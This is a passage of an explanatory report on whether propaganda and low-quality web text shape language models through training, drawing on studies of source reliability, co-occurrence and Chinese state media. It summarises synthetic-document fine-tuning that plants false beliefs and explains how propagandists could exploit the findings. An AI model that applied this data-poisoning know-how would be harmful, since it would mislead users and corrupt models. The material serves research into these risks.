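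Recognition could still help indirectly. Andreas points out that a model trained on authors who contradict each other need not hold its own belief about what they disagree on, and may only learn what each kind of author would say. Gwern thinks this happens with fiction, since models know a lot about Harry Potter but never recommend the Floo Network to someone who is late for work. If a model stored the accusation against the council as something propaganda sites say, it could describe the accusation when asked about propaganda and leave it out when asked about the water.

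To discount a text, the model would have to identify its source early enough. Gwern advises writers who quote a false statement to say beforehand that it is false, because a model in training has to predict the statement before it reaches any correction. The same problem arises when a page is recognizable as propaganda only from its last paragraph. The model also needs another answer, which it can learn from other pages if they cover the Varnholm affair properly. In a data void there are no such pages, and a model that discounted the propaganda would have to say that it doesn't know who poisoned the water.

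## Why might a model absorb text that it could recognise as weak?

The argument that a model would absorb weak text starts from the loss, which is the training penalty for each token. If the model gave a token probability p, the loss is −ln p, measured in nats. A token with a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1 nats, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6.

Suppose the next sentence in the corpus accuses Varnholm's council of poisoning the water, and the model gives the word "poisoned" a probability of only 0.01. A person who found the accusation that far-fetched would probably dismiss it, but training corrects the model more for an implausible word than for an expected one, whether or not the claim is true. The model calculates its probabilities from a score for each token, and training raises the score of the token that actually appears in proportion to 1 − p,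 where p is the probability the model gave it. That is 0.99 for "poisoned" and only 0.1 for a word the model gave a probability of 0.9.

*TruthfulQA* (2021) tests models on questions that people often get wrong. Because so many people have written the wrong answers, the standard training objective does not reward a model for answering these questions correctly.

The correction gets smaller as copies accumulate. Once the model gives the accusation a probability of 0.9, another identical page teaches it little.

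Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) found in *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it* that training on surprising text can also affect a model's output on unrelated subjects. They trained models on 1,320 short texts, one at a time, ranging from plain facts to scrambled words. After training on a text claiming that people mostly associate joy with the colour vermilion, a model also gave vermilion as a possible colour for polluted water. This spillover was common if the model had given the text's keyword a probability below about one in a thousand before training, and rare otherwise. Showing a model the text three times was enough to produce this pattern. When the researchers rewrote the most disruptive texts to lead up to the keyword gradually, the spillover in one model fell by a median of 75 per cent.

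These texts were weak mostly because their claims were implausible, and the researchers measured the probability of a single word, not whether the model believed the claims. For example, a model that calls dirty water vermilion hasn't accepted what the text said about joy. Each text was also one of only eight in a training batch, a far larger share than a web page gets in pretraining. The researchers could not explain the mechanism, but the pattern was much weaker when they put the same texts in the prompt, so it seems to come mainly from training.

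### Nine hundred crude pages and a hundred careful ones

Suppose the corpus contains 1,000 pages about why people in Varnholm fell ill. Nine hundred crude pages say that the council poisoned the water, and a hundred careful ones say that it didn't and that the cause was a burst sewer. For simplicity, count only the loss on the word that names the cause, and assume that a predictor assigns probability only to these two causes.

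| Predictor | Probability of "council" on a crude page | Probability of "council" on a careful page | Average loss per page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores style | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.33 nats |
| Favours the sewer everywhere | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.08 nats |
| Reads style | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 nats |

The predictor that ignores style matches its predictions to how often each claim appears. *PretrainRL* (2026) treats this as a main source of false answers from language models, since a model that fits its corpus also picks up imbalances in how often each fact is stated. The predictor that favours the sewer is right about Varnholm, but it mispredicts 900 of the pages and so has by far the highest loss, which means training would push a model away from it.

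If the style is visible before the word that names the cause, the predictor that uses style does best, so training favours it. It names the council after a crude opening and the sewer after a careful one. It has absorbed the propaganda well enough to reproduce it, but it has also learned the other answer.

### Whose voice does the assistant have?

A user's question often resembles neither kind of page, so the answer depends on which writers the assistant imitates. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a model learns to simulate many characters in pretraining and that post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. Developers reinforce helpful, accurate and thoughtful replies, which are more typical of the careful writers. On this account, the assistant should blame the sewer even though nine in ten pages blame the council.

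*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that early in pretraining, a model forms patterns of internal activity that correspond to character traits. Researchers could still use these patterns to steer the model after post-training. This is some evidence that post-training mostly draws on characters the model already has.

The assistant may not have a single voice, however. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a view on which post-training assembles the assistant from fragments of many speakers, in which case it could get its manner from one writer and a claim from another. *Story Imprinting* (2026) reports a result that also fits poorly with the idea that post-training selects a character. Researchers fine-tuned models on third-person stories about people, and the assistants picked up some of the characters' habits, including arbitrary ones such as talking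 about crows after an unrelated cue. No coherent character from pretraining is likely to have had those habits. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account explains.

Without the hundred careful pages, there is a data void. Nobody left in the corpus blames the sewer, so the assistant has no dissenting voice to adopt. It might say that the cause is unknown, or it might repeat the accusation in better prose. A model inclined to do either could predict the nine hundred crude pages equally well, so the training loss on those pages doesn't favour either answer. Post-training might favour the first, if it teaches the model to admit ignorance.

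### Do true claims have an advantage?

One reply to the argument from the training objective is that true claims are consistent with each other. If a sewer burst, the repair bill, the hospital records and the dates of the road closure should all agree, and a model that has learned the cause can predict all of them more easily. The model would have to memorise unrelated invented causes one by one. The truth might therefore take less capacity to represent, and training might favour it even if most pages were false.

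Simple counting can look like a preference for truth, though. If the nine hundred crude pages were split evenly among thirty culprits, each culprit would have 3 per cent of the corpus and the sewer would have 10 per cent, so a predictor that only counted pages would name the sewer.

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) describes a test that allows for this. Krestnikov trained small models from scratch on 5,000 mathematical problems, each shown once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. He compared the probability of the correct solution with the combined probability of every wrong solution his program could have produced. A model that only copied frequencies would give the correct solution 50 per cent of the total probability.

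When the errors were random, a model with 86 million weights gave the correct solution 59.0 per cent. Smaller models trained on the same problems showed no preference for it. When the errors all followed the same false rule, the correct solution got 43.5 to 48.8 per cent, depending on model size. Krestnikov attributes the scores below 50 per cent to the false solutions being slightly shorter. In another experiment, models with up to about three billion weights split almost evenly between the truth and a consistent false rule.

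When the errors were consistent, the model usually preferred whichever version was more common in the corpus. It preferred the error in 72 per cent of cases when errors made up 60 per cent of the corpus, and in 90 per cent when they made up 80 per cent. Krestnikov also replaced names consistently in Wikipedia paragraphs, so that every "France" became "Japan", and models trained on an even mix of both versions didn't favour the genuine ones.

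One consistent false rule did do slightly worse than the correct answers, and Krestnikov has no measured explanation for this. He also withdrew his earlier claim that the experiments showed compression at work. His models are far smaller than commercial ones, about which he makes no claims. The results still show that the reply from coherence depends on what kind of falsehood the corpus contains.

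A coordinated campaign is much more like the consistent rule than like random errors. Nine hundred pages that all accuse the council agree with one another as closely as true accounts would. The propagandist can invent a chemical, a date and a guilty official, and repeat them on every page. The story may still conflict with facts that the propagandist doesn't control, such as the hospital records, but the conflict can help the model only if those facts are also in the corpus.

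### Grouping truthful authors

Krestnikov gave his true and false solutions the same style, so his models had no clues to who had written them. Text on the web often does have such clues, and Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* that a model might use them to group together authors who tend to be right. For example, a formal style and agreement on certain facts might link a newspaper to a health agency, even if they write about different subjects. The model could then predict that such authors will be right about a new subject too.

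Researchers fine-tuned Alpaca, an early open assistant model, on true answers to most of the questions in TruthfulQA, then tested it on the rest. The share of truthful answers rose from 39 to 74 per cent, according to an automated judge. Fine-tuning on false answers instead reduced it to 10 per cent. Because the test questions were about facts unrelated to the training answers, the researchers inferred that training on true answers had made the model speak more like a truthful kind of author.

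But many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption, and "no" is often the right answer, so the model may partly have learned to contradict the question. On a separate set of 83 common misconceptions, scored by human judges, fine-tuning on true answers raised the score only from 54 to 59 per cent, well within the margin of error. Fine-tuning on false answers still reduced it to 31 per cent. So the evidence that a model can generalise from false answers is stronger than the evidence that it can generalise from true ones.

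Joshi and colleagues also trained a small model on invented arithmetic, in which each symbol had a right and a wrong meaning and several fictional authors used them. When some authors were right about nearly everything and others were wrong about nearly everything, the model gave mostly right answers for a reliable author, even about a symbol that author had never used. When each author was right about a different mixture of symbols, the model gave wrong answers even for the most reliable new author. So the method fails if truthful authors have nothing in common that the model can detect. The researchers say it also fails if the training data contain no true statements of the relevant kind.

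The model's internal state contained both the right and the wrong answer, whichever author was supposed to be speaking. This fits the thousand-page example, where a model can learn both the accusation and the denial and later produce either one.

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, worked out how much a model gains by keeping track of truth. In their toy corpus, each text states two facts. With probability ρ both are right, and otherwise both are random. A model that uses the first fact to work out whether the text is truthful can predict the second one better. If there are very many possible wrong answers, it saves

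H(ρ) = −ρ ln ρ − (1 − ρ) ln(1 − ρ)

nats on the second fact. When nine texts in ten are truthful, the saving is about 0.33 nats. A perfect reader of style would save the same amount on the Varnholm pages, because both problems involve identifying one of two kinds of text that occur in a ratio of nine to one.

The researchers also found signs of this in Llama 3 8B, an open model made by Meta. They had it complete a statement about which language someone speaks. After two false sentences, it assigned the correct answer less than a quarter of the probability it did after two true ones. The model seems to have inferred from the false sentences that more would follow. That is a reasonable guess for a text predictor, but it means recognising a text as false can make the model's next sentence less accurate.

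Coordinated propaganda breaks two assumptions of the toy corpus. The first is that wrong answers are random and so rarely agree with one another, but a campaign repeats the same one. The second is that the true answer is the one that usually appears with a subject. In a corpus where nine pages in ten accuse the council, a model that learned truth this way, with no help from style or other facts, would treat the accusation as true and the careful pages as suspect.

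### Quality is a pattern too

A language model can learn to judge the quality of a text from statistical patterns, although people sometimes argue that it can't. For example, if pages with spelling mistakes contradict the rest of the corpus more often than edited pages do, a model can learn this and give less weight to a new page with such mistakes.

Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, found evidence of such habits. They fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B, an earlier Meta model, on conflicting biographies of invented people. The model then gave a higher probability to the newspaper-style version than to the novel-style one 63.9 per cent of the time, and to the well-spelled version than to the misspelled one 59.5 per cent of the time. These preferences are modest, but nobody had told the model which style to trust. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) similarly found that when the training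 data contained a lot of junk, models learned the useful text better if it carried a tag such as a website's name. These models weren't told which tags were good either.

The same experiments suggest how a propagandist could exploit such a habit. Li and colleagues added plain biographies of some of the people to the corpus, and nine in ten of these agreed with the novel-style version. The model then favoured the novel-style version for other people too, even though the corpus was evenly split about them. It had apparently learned to favour whichever style agreed with most of the other text.

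Agreement with other text is probably a good guide to whether a claim is true on most subjects, and nine hundred pages about one small port are unlikely to change what a large model has learned about crude writing in general. A bigger campaign might change it by filling its sites with ordinary, accurate news in the same style as its false stories. DC Weekly apparently used copied articles in a similar way, to pass for a real newspaper.

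## Does training give less weight to poor documents?

Researchers can test this most directly by training a model on some claims, varying the quality of the documents that contain them, and then checking its answers. Two groups have done this, and their results seem to conflict. One group found that a model relied more on new statements if they carried the mark of a source that had been right before. The other found that the people and institutions a document cited made almost no difference. Models in that study often learned a false claim even when the document opened with a notice that it was false.

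### A source with a track record

*Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources* (Krasheninnikov et al., 2024) describes an experiment that gave a model two invented sources and let it learn which one was accurate. The researchers took facts about 4,000 famous people and replaced most of the names with random strings, so that Cleopatra might become "xyz". Some training texts were questions and answers about these people, such as what xyz did (she was a queen). Others were definitions, which identified the person a string stood for.

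Every definition began with one of two tags, which were also random strings and worked rather like the names of two newspapers. Definitions with the reliable tag always agreed with the questions and answers, while those with the unreliable tag never did. For example, an unreliable definition might identify "abc" as Socrates when the answers showed that abc had lived in the United Kingdom.

The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new strings, some with the reliable tag and some with the other. The training data had no questions and answers to check these definitions against, so treating the tags differently could not reduce the training loss. When the researchers later asked about the people the strings stood for, the model answered better if the definition had carried the reliable tag.

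The researchers mainly used Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion weights, and repeated the experiment twenty times with different random strings. They call the differences "small but significant". Among Pythia models of different sizes, the effect first became noticeable at one billion weights and was stronger in larger models. It also appeared in Llama 2 7B, in an image-recognition network, and very weakly in a tiny model they trained from scratch on number puzzles.

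The training losses were essentially identical, so the model had learned to predict both kinds of definition equally well. Its performance differed only when it had to use a definition to answer something else. So a model can learn a text without fully relying on it, and the argument from comprehension applies to training data only if this is possible.

This can happen without the model thinking about the source and deciding to discount it. Each training step moves the weights in some direction, and the researchers suspect that, after the first stage, a step on a reliably tagged definition also tended to move the weights in a direction that helped with questions about that person. They measured the directions for definitions and questions before the second stage and found that they were more alike for the reliable tag. With the usual word order, a simple classifier could not work out from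 the model's internal state which tag had come with a person's definition, so the model probably wasn't recalling the source as it answered. The researchers consider their explanation incomplete.

A propagandist could exploit this tendency by being accurate most of the time. In another version of the experiment, the researchers made the tags less reliable signs of accuracy. When the good source was right about 95 per cent of the people it defined, the model relied more on that source's false definitions than on true definitions from the bad source, even though the training answers contradicted the false ones. When the tags were unrelated to accuracy, the model ignored them.

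When the tag came after the name instead of before it, the effect was weaker on one test and absent on another. This supports Gwern's advice to say that a statement is false before quoting it.

The researchers also tested a source with no track record by giving some definitions a tag the model had never seen. When they asked the model directly for a person's name, it did better with these definitions than with those from the reliable source. They couldn't explain this, and the result reversed when they trained the model on everything in a single stage. If the result holds more generally, a propagandist whose site has a bad reputation could avoid the discount by opening a new site.

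These results come from toy data, in which a source was a short string in a fixed place and its accuracy was easy to check. The effect weakened when the researchers used larger batches, meaning more texts for each weight update. It nearly vanished when each update used the whole dataset, although the model then did worse at everything. Commercial developers also use large batches, but each batch is a tiny fraction of the corpus, so it is hard to say what this implies for their models.

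### Forty thousand documents for one false claim

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used more realistic documents and a much larger model, Llama 3.3 70B. They wanted to know whether fine-tuning on synthetic documents could make the model believe something false or only teach it to repeat the words.

For each claim, the researchers wrote a several-paragraph description of a world in which it was true. Another language model turned this into 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, including news articles, academic papers and textbooks. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama on these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages, usually implanting one claim at a time. Generating the documents for a claim cost about 80 dollars, or 16 with a cheaper model.

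They chose 24 claims and sorted them into four classes by how much the model already knew against them.

| Class | Example | What the model already knew |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing that contradicted it |
| Event before the training data ended | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports that contradicted it |
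| Subtle falsehood | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Enough to see the error on inspection |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Basic science or history that ruled it out |

In one set of tests, the researchers checked whether a model used a claim that the prompt didn't mention. A model trained on documents saying that bakers bake cakes at 450 °F (the usual temperature is 350 °F) had to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, and estimate what a bakery spends on maintaining its equipment. Another model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth, and the researchers left out answers that did not clearly fit either.

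The trained models usually answered as though the claims were true, but they often failed to act on the egregious ones. Some claims also changed answers on other subjects. The false law of gravity, for instance, changed a model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. The documents were all in English, but models also gave the false answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. If pretraining works the same way, a propagandist may be able to get a claim into a model's answers in dozens of languages without translating it.

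Other tests challenged the trained models' belief in the false claim. The researchers told the models that they had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles, but this reduced belief only slightly. When asked what was wrong with a text containing the claim, the models usually missed the claim unless it was one of the least plausible. When Claude argued against the claim over four turns, the models often argued back, citing made-up details from the documents.

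These tests did not always give consistent results. A model trained on the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as an error when asked to criticise a text. By the standard set at the start, that model fell short of believing the law, though the baking model comes much closer to having a belief.

### Thinking for longer

A model that reasons before it answers might detect that a planted claim conflicts with the rest of its knowledge. Slocum and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and six claims from the three classes that conflicted with its existing knowledge. They tried several prompts to make it reason more, such as requiring thirty steps or asking it to reason as if for a full working day. They also told it to question how reliable its knowledge was.

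None of these methods consistently reduced belief in the claims. The model changed its position while reasoning in 10 per cent of cases or fewer. When it did, it usually moved towards the truth on egregious claims and towards the falsehood on more plausible ones. In one answer about cakes, it gave 350 °F as the common advice but still chose 450 °F.

This is evidence against the second half of Alexander's dilemma, in which a model thinks a question through for itself and the volume of text stops mattering, because the volume of text had changed what the model reasoned from. The researchers tested only up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning because the model repeated itself beyond that, but newer models can reason productively for much longer. They also point out that developers hadn't trained these models to question their own deeply held beliefs, but might do so in future.

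### Inside the model

A model might act as if a claim were true and still represent it as false. The researchers checked for this with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's internal activity to tell ordinary true statements from false ones. For most of the planted claims, the probe classified the falsehood as true and the original fact as false. The main exceptions were egregious claims.

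They then tried a harder test on a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, in which they had planted twenty false claims and twenty true ones. This time they trained the probe specifically to detect planted falsehoods, and tested it each time on a subject it had not been trained on. The probe detected most of them, but it missed every claim about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

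The probe may have caught some claims that the model believed. The synthetic documents used words such as "surprising" far more often than ordinary web pages do, and the researchers think the probe may have picked up on such quirks. The test is therefore better evidence about the claims that escaped detection, which the probe could not distinguish from real knowledge.

### Which flaws in the documents mattered

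To find out what made the documents work, Slocum and colleagues had a language model revise them in different ways. Some experiments began with poor first drafts, which contained contradictions, left the claim vague, and still had placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Others changed the finished documents.

| Change to the documents | Effect on belief in the false claim |
|---|---|
| Removing details that contradicted the invented story | Much stronger |
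| Supporting the claim more clearly and directly | Much stronger |
| Making the documents more realistic | Much less effect than the two changes above |
| Citing famous people and institutions, invented ones, or none | No difference |
| Replacing technical language with everyday words | Weaker on some tests |
| Adding a warning that the document is false | Weaker only for egregious claims |
| Using more varied documents, with the same total number | Little change on direct questions, much stronger on indirect ones |

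Of the five kinds of low quality, these experiments give the most evidence about unreliable sources and signs of mass production, and neither seems to have done much to stop the model from believing the documents. The evidence on bad prose is less clear. Rewriting the documents in everyday words, which isn't the same as writing them badly, also made many of them more generic, so the researchers couldn't tell which change had weakened the model's belief.

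The experiment didn't test poor arguments separately. Its documents that directly support a claim could either give good reasons for it or just assert it several times. Consistency doesn't require good reasons either, since a propagandist can repeat the same invented details on every page. So these results can't show whether the models were persuaded in the strict sense.

One warning, placed at the top of every document, said that the text was synthetic and that somebody had inserted it to make language models believe something false. A longer version also identified the false details. Neither warning had much effect except on the egregious claims. Yet when the researchers asked models whether such documents were trustworthy, the models easily found the warning and recognised that the documents were false. Even without a warning, the original Llama model rated the documents on most subjects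 as highly synthetic, but training on them still changed its answers.

This is much stronger evidence of a gap between noticing a flaw and acting on it than the experiments with advice and sponsorships, because here the flaw was stated at the top of the page. The researchers can't say whether the model failed to apply its judgement during training or recognised that the text was false and learned the claim anyway. They also trained one set of models on 40,000 paraphrases of a blog post about synthetic document fine-tuning before using the technique on them, and those models learned the false claims just as well. Reading a great deal about LLM grooming may therefore not make a model harder to groom.

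Only one kind of label completely stopped the models from adopting the false claims. The researchers trained models on conversations in which an instruction gave the false facts, said that they were false, and told the model to pretend they were true. After this training, the models answered truthfully when the instruction was removed. The researchers suspect that the training changed how the models play a role without changing their ordinary answers. The same instruction worked less well at the top of an ordinary document. Web pages don't normally tell a model to play a role, so propaganda is more likely to resemble the documents with warnings, and most of it has no warning.

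### Copies, variety and quantity

Dougan's remark that diverse information has more influence on training partly fits these results. A model trained on paraphrases of a single description gave the false answer to direct questions about as often as a model trained on varied documents, but it was much less likely to use the claim in other tasks. Copying an article across hundreds of sites might therefore change what a model says when asked about Varnholm's water without affecting whether it recommends the town to tourists.

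Repeating documents can make up for having fewer of them when a claim is plausible. The researchers kept the amount of training fixed and reduced the number of different documents, so the model saw each one more often. This had little effect on belief in the more plausible claims. But for one egregious claim, reducing the number of documents from 40,000 to 2,000 lowered belief from 80 to 50 per cent.

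They also reduced the total amount of training. With 500 documents, the models mostly gave true answers. False answers typically began to appear between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. By 10,000, belief in the more plausible claims was already high on direct questions, while belief in egregious claims kept rising with more documents.

We can't infer from these numbers how many web pages a propagandist needs, because half of the documents in the main experiments' fine-tuning set supported the claim, whereas such documents would be a tiny fraction of a pretraining corpus. The AI Futures Project was also right to worry that fine-tuning makes documents unusually salient. Without precautions, models sometimes brought up the planted subject in answers that had little to do with it. One model that had learned false trial results for a drug mentioned the drug when a user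 asked for help with a novel about a pharmaceutical salesman. Mixing in ordinary web pages helped, and so did starting each synthetic document with a marker that the model was not trained to predict. The final models still mentioned the planted subjects somewhat more often than the original model did.

### Implausible claims

Slocum and colleagues found the clearest sign of resistance when they varied the plausibility of the claim, rather than the other factors they tested. They measured plausibility before training by asking the model to rate each claim from 1 (impossible) to 10 (true), and by recording the probability it assigned to the false option in multiple-choice questions. The ratings were fairly poor predictors of how well a claim would take hold. The probabilities were much better, accounting for roughly 60 per cent of the variation between claims on most tests.

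Implausible claims were harder to plant, even though training corrects a model more for a surprising word than for an expected one. A large correction to one sentence leaves most of what the model knows about gravity in place. The model still associates planets, tides and satellites with the inverse square law, and the false law has to replace it in each of these contexts before the model will use the false law consistently. That would explain why egregious claims needed more documents and why the model didn't maintain them under questioning.

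Existing knowledge therefore gives a model some protection, but not where it would be most useful. Propagandists usually write about recent events rather than settled facts such as the law of gravity, and a model has no knowledge to check a claim against if the event happened after its training data ended. The same problem applies to the accusation against Varnholm's council, even if it is several years old, because the model has probably never read anything else about the town's water. The protection also depends on the claim being implausible to the model, and a story that a local resident finds ridiculous may seem ordinary to a model that knows nothing about the people involved.

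Greater size didn't protect models either. The researchers planted six claims in models from three open families, with 1 to 72 billion weights, and the larger models believed the claims at least as firmly as the smaller ones. Some of their best results came from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model they trained on conversations instead of documents. They suggest that larger models generalise better from a small amount of fine-tuning data. If so, some of the ability that helps a capable model recognise propaganda also helps it learn from propaganda. These models all date from 2025 or earlier, though, and today's best models might behave differently.

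### The same claim in a prompt

Slocum and colleagues also tried to convince the model by prompting it instead of training it. They had Claude write twenty prompts, each as convincing as possible, and used the most effective one for each claim. The prompted model used the claims in practical tasks and indirect reasoning, much as the trained models did.

However, the model gave up a claim far more easily when it came from a prompt. Belief fell substantially when the researchers told the model to scrutinise what it had learned, and it often abandoned the claim when another model argued against it. This is probably because the model could still check the prompt against what it had learned in pretraining, whereas training on the documents had changed that knowledge. The model's behaviour under pressure is a better guide than the probe, which didn't show this difference because it classed most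 claims from prompts as true as well.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also ran their experiment with the definitions in the prompt, directly before the questions. The model learned to use definitions with the reliable tag and to ignore those with the unreliable one. A model can apply a source label as it answers when the label and the question appear together, but when it sees the labelled text only in training, it has to have already learned to respond differently to text with that label.

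### How both results can be right

Krasheninnikov and colleagues showed that training can give less weight to an unreliable source. Slocum and colleagues looked for a similar effect in realistic documents and found no strong one. Both could be right, for several reasons.

The tags were much clearer signals than anything on the web. In the main experiment, each tag was either always right or always wrong, and the model had just seen thousands of examples of this. A famous university's name is much less informative, since people cite it in good articles, bad articles and forgeries. Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that the effect shrank as their tags became less informative, so a weak natural cue might have an effect too small to notice. An invented institution has no track record, so it resembles the tag that the model had never seen, which the model did not treat as unreliable.

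The two studies also used very different amounts of text. Krasheninnikov and colleagues taught the model about each new person with a single short definition, shown ten times, so even a slight difference in weight could affect the answers. Slocum and colleagues used thousands of documents per claim. If their model gave documents without credible sources a quarter of the usual weight, forty thousand of them would count as ten thousand, which was already enough to establish the more plausible claims. A large reduction in weight could therefore fail to show up in the results.

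Finally, every synthetic document in Slocum's main experiments supported the false claim, so only the model's older knowledge weighed against it. A preference for better sources matters most when good and bad sources disagree. Li and colleagues came closer to testing that with conflicting biographies, and found only modest preferences. If careful pages counted twice as much as crude ones, the nine hundred crude pages accusing Varnholm's council would still outweigh the hundred careful ones by 4.5 to 1.

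The result from Krasheninnikov and colleagues therefore helps most when a claim appears only a few times or when the two sides are nearly balanced. A propagandist who can publish in bulk would try to avoid both.

### When the most common answer wins

The experiments so far used fine-tuning or very small models. Kang and Choi (2023), in *Impact of Co-occurrence on Factual Knowledge of Large Language Models*, looked for an effect of quantity in ordinary pretraining. They studied four open models with a public training corpus. The largest, GPT-J, had six billion weights. For thousands of facts, such as the capital of Canada, they counted how many documents in the corpus mentioned both the subject and each possible answer.

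The models answered less accurately when the right answer rarely appeared alongside the subject in the corpus. In 38 per cent of GPT-J's mistakes, its wrong answer appeared with the subject more often than the right one did. For example, GPT-J said that Google owned Bell Labs. The corpus had 5,167 documents that mentioned both, but only 1,744 that mentioned Bell Labs and its actual owner, Nokia.

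For the rarest right answers, the figure was 95 per cent, but almost any wrong answer will appear with the subject more often than a right answer that hardly ever does. Better evidence is that the wrong answers appeared fairly often with the subject and were not just random words. Another result supports the same conclusion. For each kind of question, the researchers listed the possible answers and picked whichever appeared most often with the subject. This simple method was right about 60 per cent of the time, as often as GPT-J choosing from the same answers.

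GPT-3.5 and versions of ChatGPT were also less accurate on rare facts, although the researchers had to estimate rarity from the open corpus because OpenAI's training data is private. Fine-tuning on correct answers improved the open models overall, but they still did poorly on facts that were rare in pretraining, including some that had just appeared in fine-tuning. This is some evidence that text seen in large amounts during pretraining continues to affect a model later.

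Kang and Choi counted how often words appeared in the same document, regardless of what the document claimed, so an article explaining that Google doesn't own Bell Labs would add to the count for Google. Zhang, Li and Wu found in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models* that models fine-tuned on a small amount of text tend to learn which words occur together instead of the facts that connect them. So if newspapers published hundreds of articles denying that Varnholm's council poisoned the water, they might strengthen a model's association between the council and the poison. Neither study tested denials, but the possibility is harder to dismiss because Slocum's warnings failed.

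In Kang and Choi's study, whatever weighting by quality the models had learned was often not enough for them to give a correct answer that was rare in their corpus. This doesn't show that models ignore quality, because Kang and Choi didn't measure the quality of the documents. A thousand good pages might have had more influence than a thousand bad ones.

### Junk that crowds out knowledge

Poor text can also make a model worse at learning from good text, without convincing it of anything. In *Physics of Language Models*, researchers trained small models on invented biographies. One eighth of the training tokens described people whose details the researchers wanted the models to learn. The rest came from "junk" biographies, drawn from a pool of a hundred million other people.

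When each useful fact appeared a hundred times in training, the junk reduced the amount of useful knowledge a model could store by a factor of 20. Repeating each useful fact a thousand times mostly repaired the loss, and the model then stored only 1.3 times less than one trained on a hundred exposures without junk. Labelling the useful texts with something like a website's name cut the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2 without the extra repetition.

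This junk wasn't low-quality in any of the five senses used here. The biographies were grammatical and no less plausible than the useful ones. They did harm because they contained so many different facts, each too rare to be worth learning. When the junk repeated the same few facts, it did no harm. A campaign that publishes one accusation thousands of times is more like this repetitive junk, so it probably wouldn't stop a model from learning other things, though the model could still learn the accusation.

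The label marked texts whose facts came up repeatedly, so the model gained most from learning them, rather than texts that were accurate. Training might give the same kind of preference to a propaganda site that keeps repeating its claims. Krasheninnikov's tags, by contrast, marked statements that agreed with evidence elsewhere in the training data. A propagandist could imitate that only by being accurate or by also supplying the supporting evidence.

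The effect of the proportion of useful text can also be hard to predict from small experiments. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed a small amount of text dense with facts into ordinary web text. The amount a model learned from the dense text sometimes jumped abruptly as the mixture or the size of the model changed. If models learn planted claims in the same way, a campaign that has no measurable effect on one model could have a large effect on a bigger model trained on nearly the same web text.

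## Has state propaganda in training data changed what models say?

Newspapers across China regularly print articles written by the government. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) investigated whether this text has changed what ChatGPT and Claude say, even though the Chinese government doesn't control the companies that make them. Any effect would have come through the companies' ordinary training, whereas Slocum and colleagues planted synthetic documents for an experiment.

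The researchers call this text "state-coordinated media" because people often use the word "propaganda" to attack media they oppose, but the text fits this report's definition of propaganda. They ran six studies and say that none is decisive by itself.

### State text in a public corpus

The researchers started with two collections of state text. One contained 530,694 newspaper articles that earlier research had traced to government scripts, and the other 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. They compared both with CulturaX, a public training corpus built from web crawls, with about 189 million documents in Chinese.

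Pages were matched by the five-word sequences they shared. If no sequence repeats within a page, the similarity of two pages is s ÷ √(a·b), where a and b are the numbers of sequences on each page and s is the number they share. Two pages with 500 sequences each and 100 in common score 0.2, the threshold for a match. Two research assistants checked a sample of pairs just above the threshold. One judged that 86 per cent involved copying, and the other judged that 95 per cent did.

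About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64 per cent of the Chinese part of the corpus. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, 3 to 24 per cent matched, depending on the keyword. The share for football and the weather was close to the overall rate.

Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs*, the researchers' account for general readers, says that state-produced news is 41 times more common in such a corpus than Chinese-language Wikipedia. That figure counts state phrasing found anywhere on the web, but counts only Wikipedia's own pages. When the researchers also searched for Wikipedia's text anywhere on the web, state text was about 12 times more common.

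Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from a known government or news website. The ten sites with the most matches included a biotechnology company, a machinery manufacturer and a site for reading fiction. Brandon Stewart, one of the researchers, explains in Princeton SPIA's *The Impact of Government-Controlled Media on LLMs* (2026) that state phrasing passes through newspapers, apps and reposts until it looks like ordinary web text. A model that had learned to discount text from a state news agency would have little evidence of the sentences' origin when they appeared on a machinery manufacturer's website.

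### Phrases that models can complete

OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so the researchers looked for signs that the companies' models had memorised state text. They picked 1,000 twenty-word phrases especially typical of that text and gave each model the first ten words of each phrase. They counted a phrase as memorised if turning the model's ending into the real one meant changing fewer than 40 per cent of the characters.

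Five models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of the phrases, a rate at least as high as for typical phrases from the rest of CulturaX. The researchers also tested longer passages from 6,499 articles, each printed by at least thirty newspapers on the same day. The models reproduced 37 different three-sentence passages, so the companies had probably trained on whole state articles and not just on pages that repeated slogans from them.

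But a model can memorise a phrase without believing it. Many of the state phrases were stock formulas, such as a list of the "Four Consciousnesses" and "Four Confidences" that party members should have. Among the ordinary web phrases, a model perfectly completed a website's notice that republishing an article doesn't imply agreement with its views. The model presumably hadn't adopted a position on republishing articles, and it needn't have adopted the party's position either.

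### Training a model on scripted news

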